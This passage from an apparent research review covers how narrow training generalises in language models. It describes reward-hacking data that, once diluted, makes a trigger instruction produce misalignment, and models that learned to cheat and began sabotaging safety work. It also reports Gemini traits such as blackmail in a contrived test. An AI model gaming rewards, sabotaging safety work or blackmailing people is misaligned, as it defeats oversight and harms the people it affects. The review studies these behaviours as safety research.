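Narrow training data can cause broad changes even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley's team trained the model mentioned earlier on archaic bird names, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The answers suggest that the model inferred when its examples were written. But the answers alone don't show whether training strengthened an internal representation of the 19th century, or whether the model had one before training.

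In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) added harmless examples to the bird names and several other datasets to study the effect. In one experiment, they trained a model on examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Every reward-hacking example included an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the data was reward hacking and the rest was harmless, the rate rose to 16% under that instruction but did not change under an ordinary assistant prompt.

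Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the reward-hacking examples, the task and the instruction always appear together, so training can link the bad behaviour to either one. Suppose, for example, that the shift towards bad behaviour is 2a + c, where a is the weight on the task and c the weight on the instruction, and that the examples require a shift of 5. The smallest weights that fit are a = 2 and c = 1, so in a conversation with the instruction but not the task, the shift is only 1. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the instruction and require no shift, forces a to 0 and c to 5, so the instruction alone produces the full shift.

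This qualifies the advice to mix in more data. Mixing makes the internal traces on ordinary text fainter, but in some cases this may be because the behaviour now depends on a trigger that ordinary web text does not contain. However, Clarke and colleagues mixed in clean examples formatted like the poisoned ones, whereas Minder and colleagues added unrelated web text, which is less likely to make the model rely on a trigger.

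### Reinforcement learning can spread bad or good behaviour

Reward hacking can also arise during a model's own training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in an environment closer to the one developers use. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the models first learned facts about reward hacks and were then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where they could cheat. Around the time they learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. An intervention similar to inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour.

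The timing suggests that learning to cheat and becoming misaligned are linked, but this is behavioural evidence, so it cannot show whether the two depend on the same representation. The most relevant internal evidence is still that OpenAI's toxic persona feature was more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the usual data with the same compute, the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen improvements were statistically significant, and one evaluation became significantly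 worse. The score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On questions adapted from the original study of emergent misalignment, however, the gain was only 3.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations from twelve subject areas, and it improved on 44 of 53 evaluations. The conversations alone do not explain the improvement, because when the researchers kept them but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. More frequent refusals account for only part of the effect. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered.

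This reinforcement learning may also protect a model against later narrow training. When the model was further trained on bad medical advice, its alignment score on the emergent misalignment evaluation fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without this reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, because the comparison model had skipped the whole stage.

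Jagadeesh and colleagues interpret their results as showing that training can establish personas, some kinds more deeply than others. Their main experiments measure only behaviour, so they rely on the earlier studies of features in GPT-4o for evidence about internal representations. The size account could explain the results just as well, since making a model's answers more careful in general may take a smaller change in the weights than making only its health answers more careful. Measuring the toxic persona and assistant features before and after the health training would at least show whether good and bad behaviour spread through the same representations.

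### Traits that survive filtering in Gemini

In commercial models, researchers do not usually know in advance which examples caused a trait. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that most of the safety-relevant traits they examined in Gemini seem to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than from reinforcement learning. Deleting the examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove it, although this finding suggests that it should work. Engels, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated why in a June 2026 follow-up.

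They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from the public training data of another model, Olmo 3, and trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them in two separate runs. One run used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other used the original answers in the Olmo data, which other models had written.

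The model learned to doubt the date and to blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely did not when trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. Negative emotion depended more on the training prompts and hardly on which model wrote the answers. Since the traits responded differently, a single internal variable for "being Gemini" is unlikely to control all three. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because the model that wrote the answers and the model trained on them started from different weights.

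The researchers then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. For the date, they selected the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts produced the trait, and replacing only these answers with Olmo's removed it. But when the researchers deleted the same prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the trait remained almost as strong.

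The remaining examples can evidently produce the trait on their own, unless good answers to the most relevant prompts counteract them. A persona could explain this if the rest of Gemini's answers still imply a character that doubts the date. A simpler possibility is that the filter misses mild versions of the trait. Deleting examples, like blocking a feature during training, removes an important cause but leaves the model other ways to learn the behaviour. When the feature was blocked, misalignment returned through other directions.

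Engels, Nanda and colleagues still do not know which of the examples left after filtering, or which properties of them, pass on the traits. They compared training data and behaviour but did not measure activations. Their models are unusually well suited to an internal comparison. For date confusion, one model keeps the trait after those 734 prompts are deleted, and another loses it when the responses are replaced with Olmo's answers. The two models differ only in whether their training included those answers, about 7% of the data.
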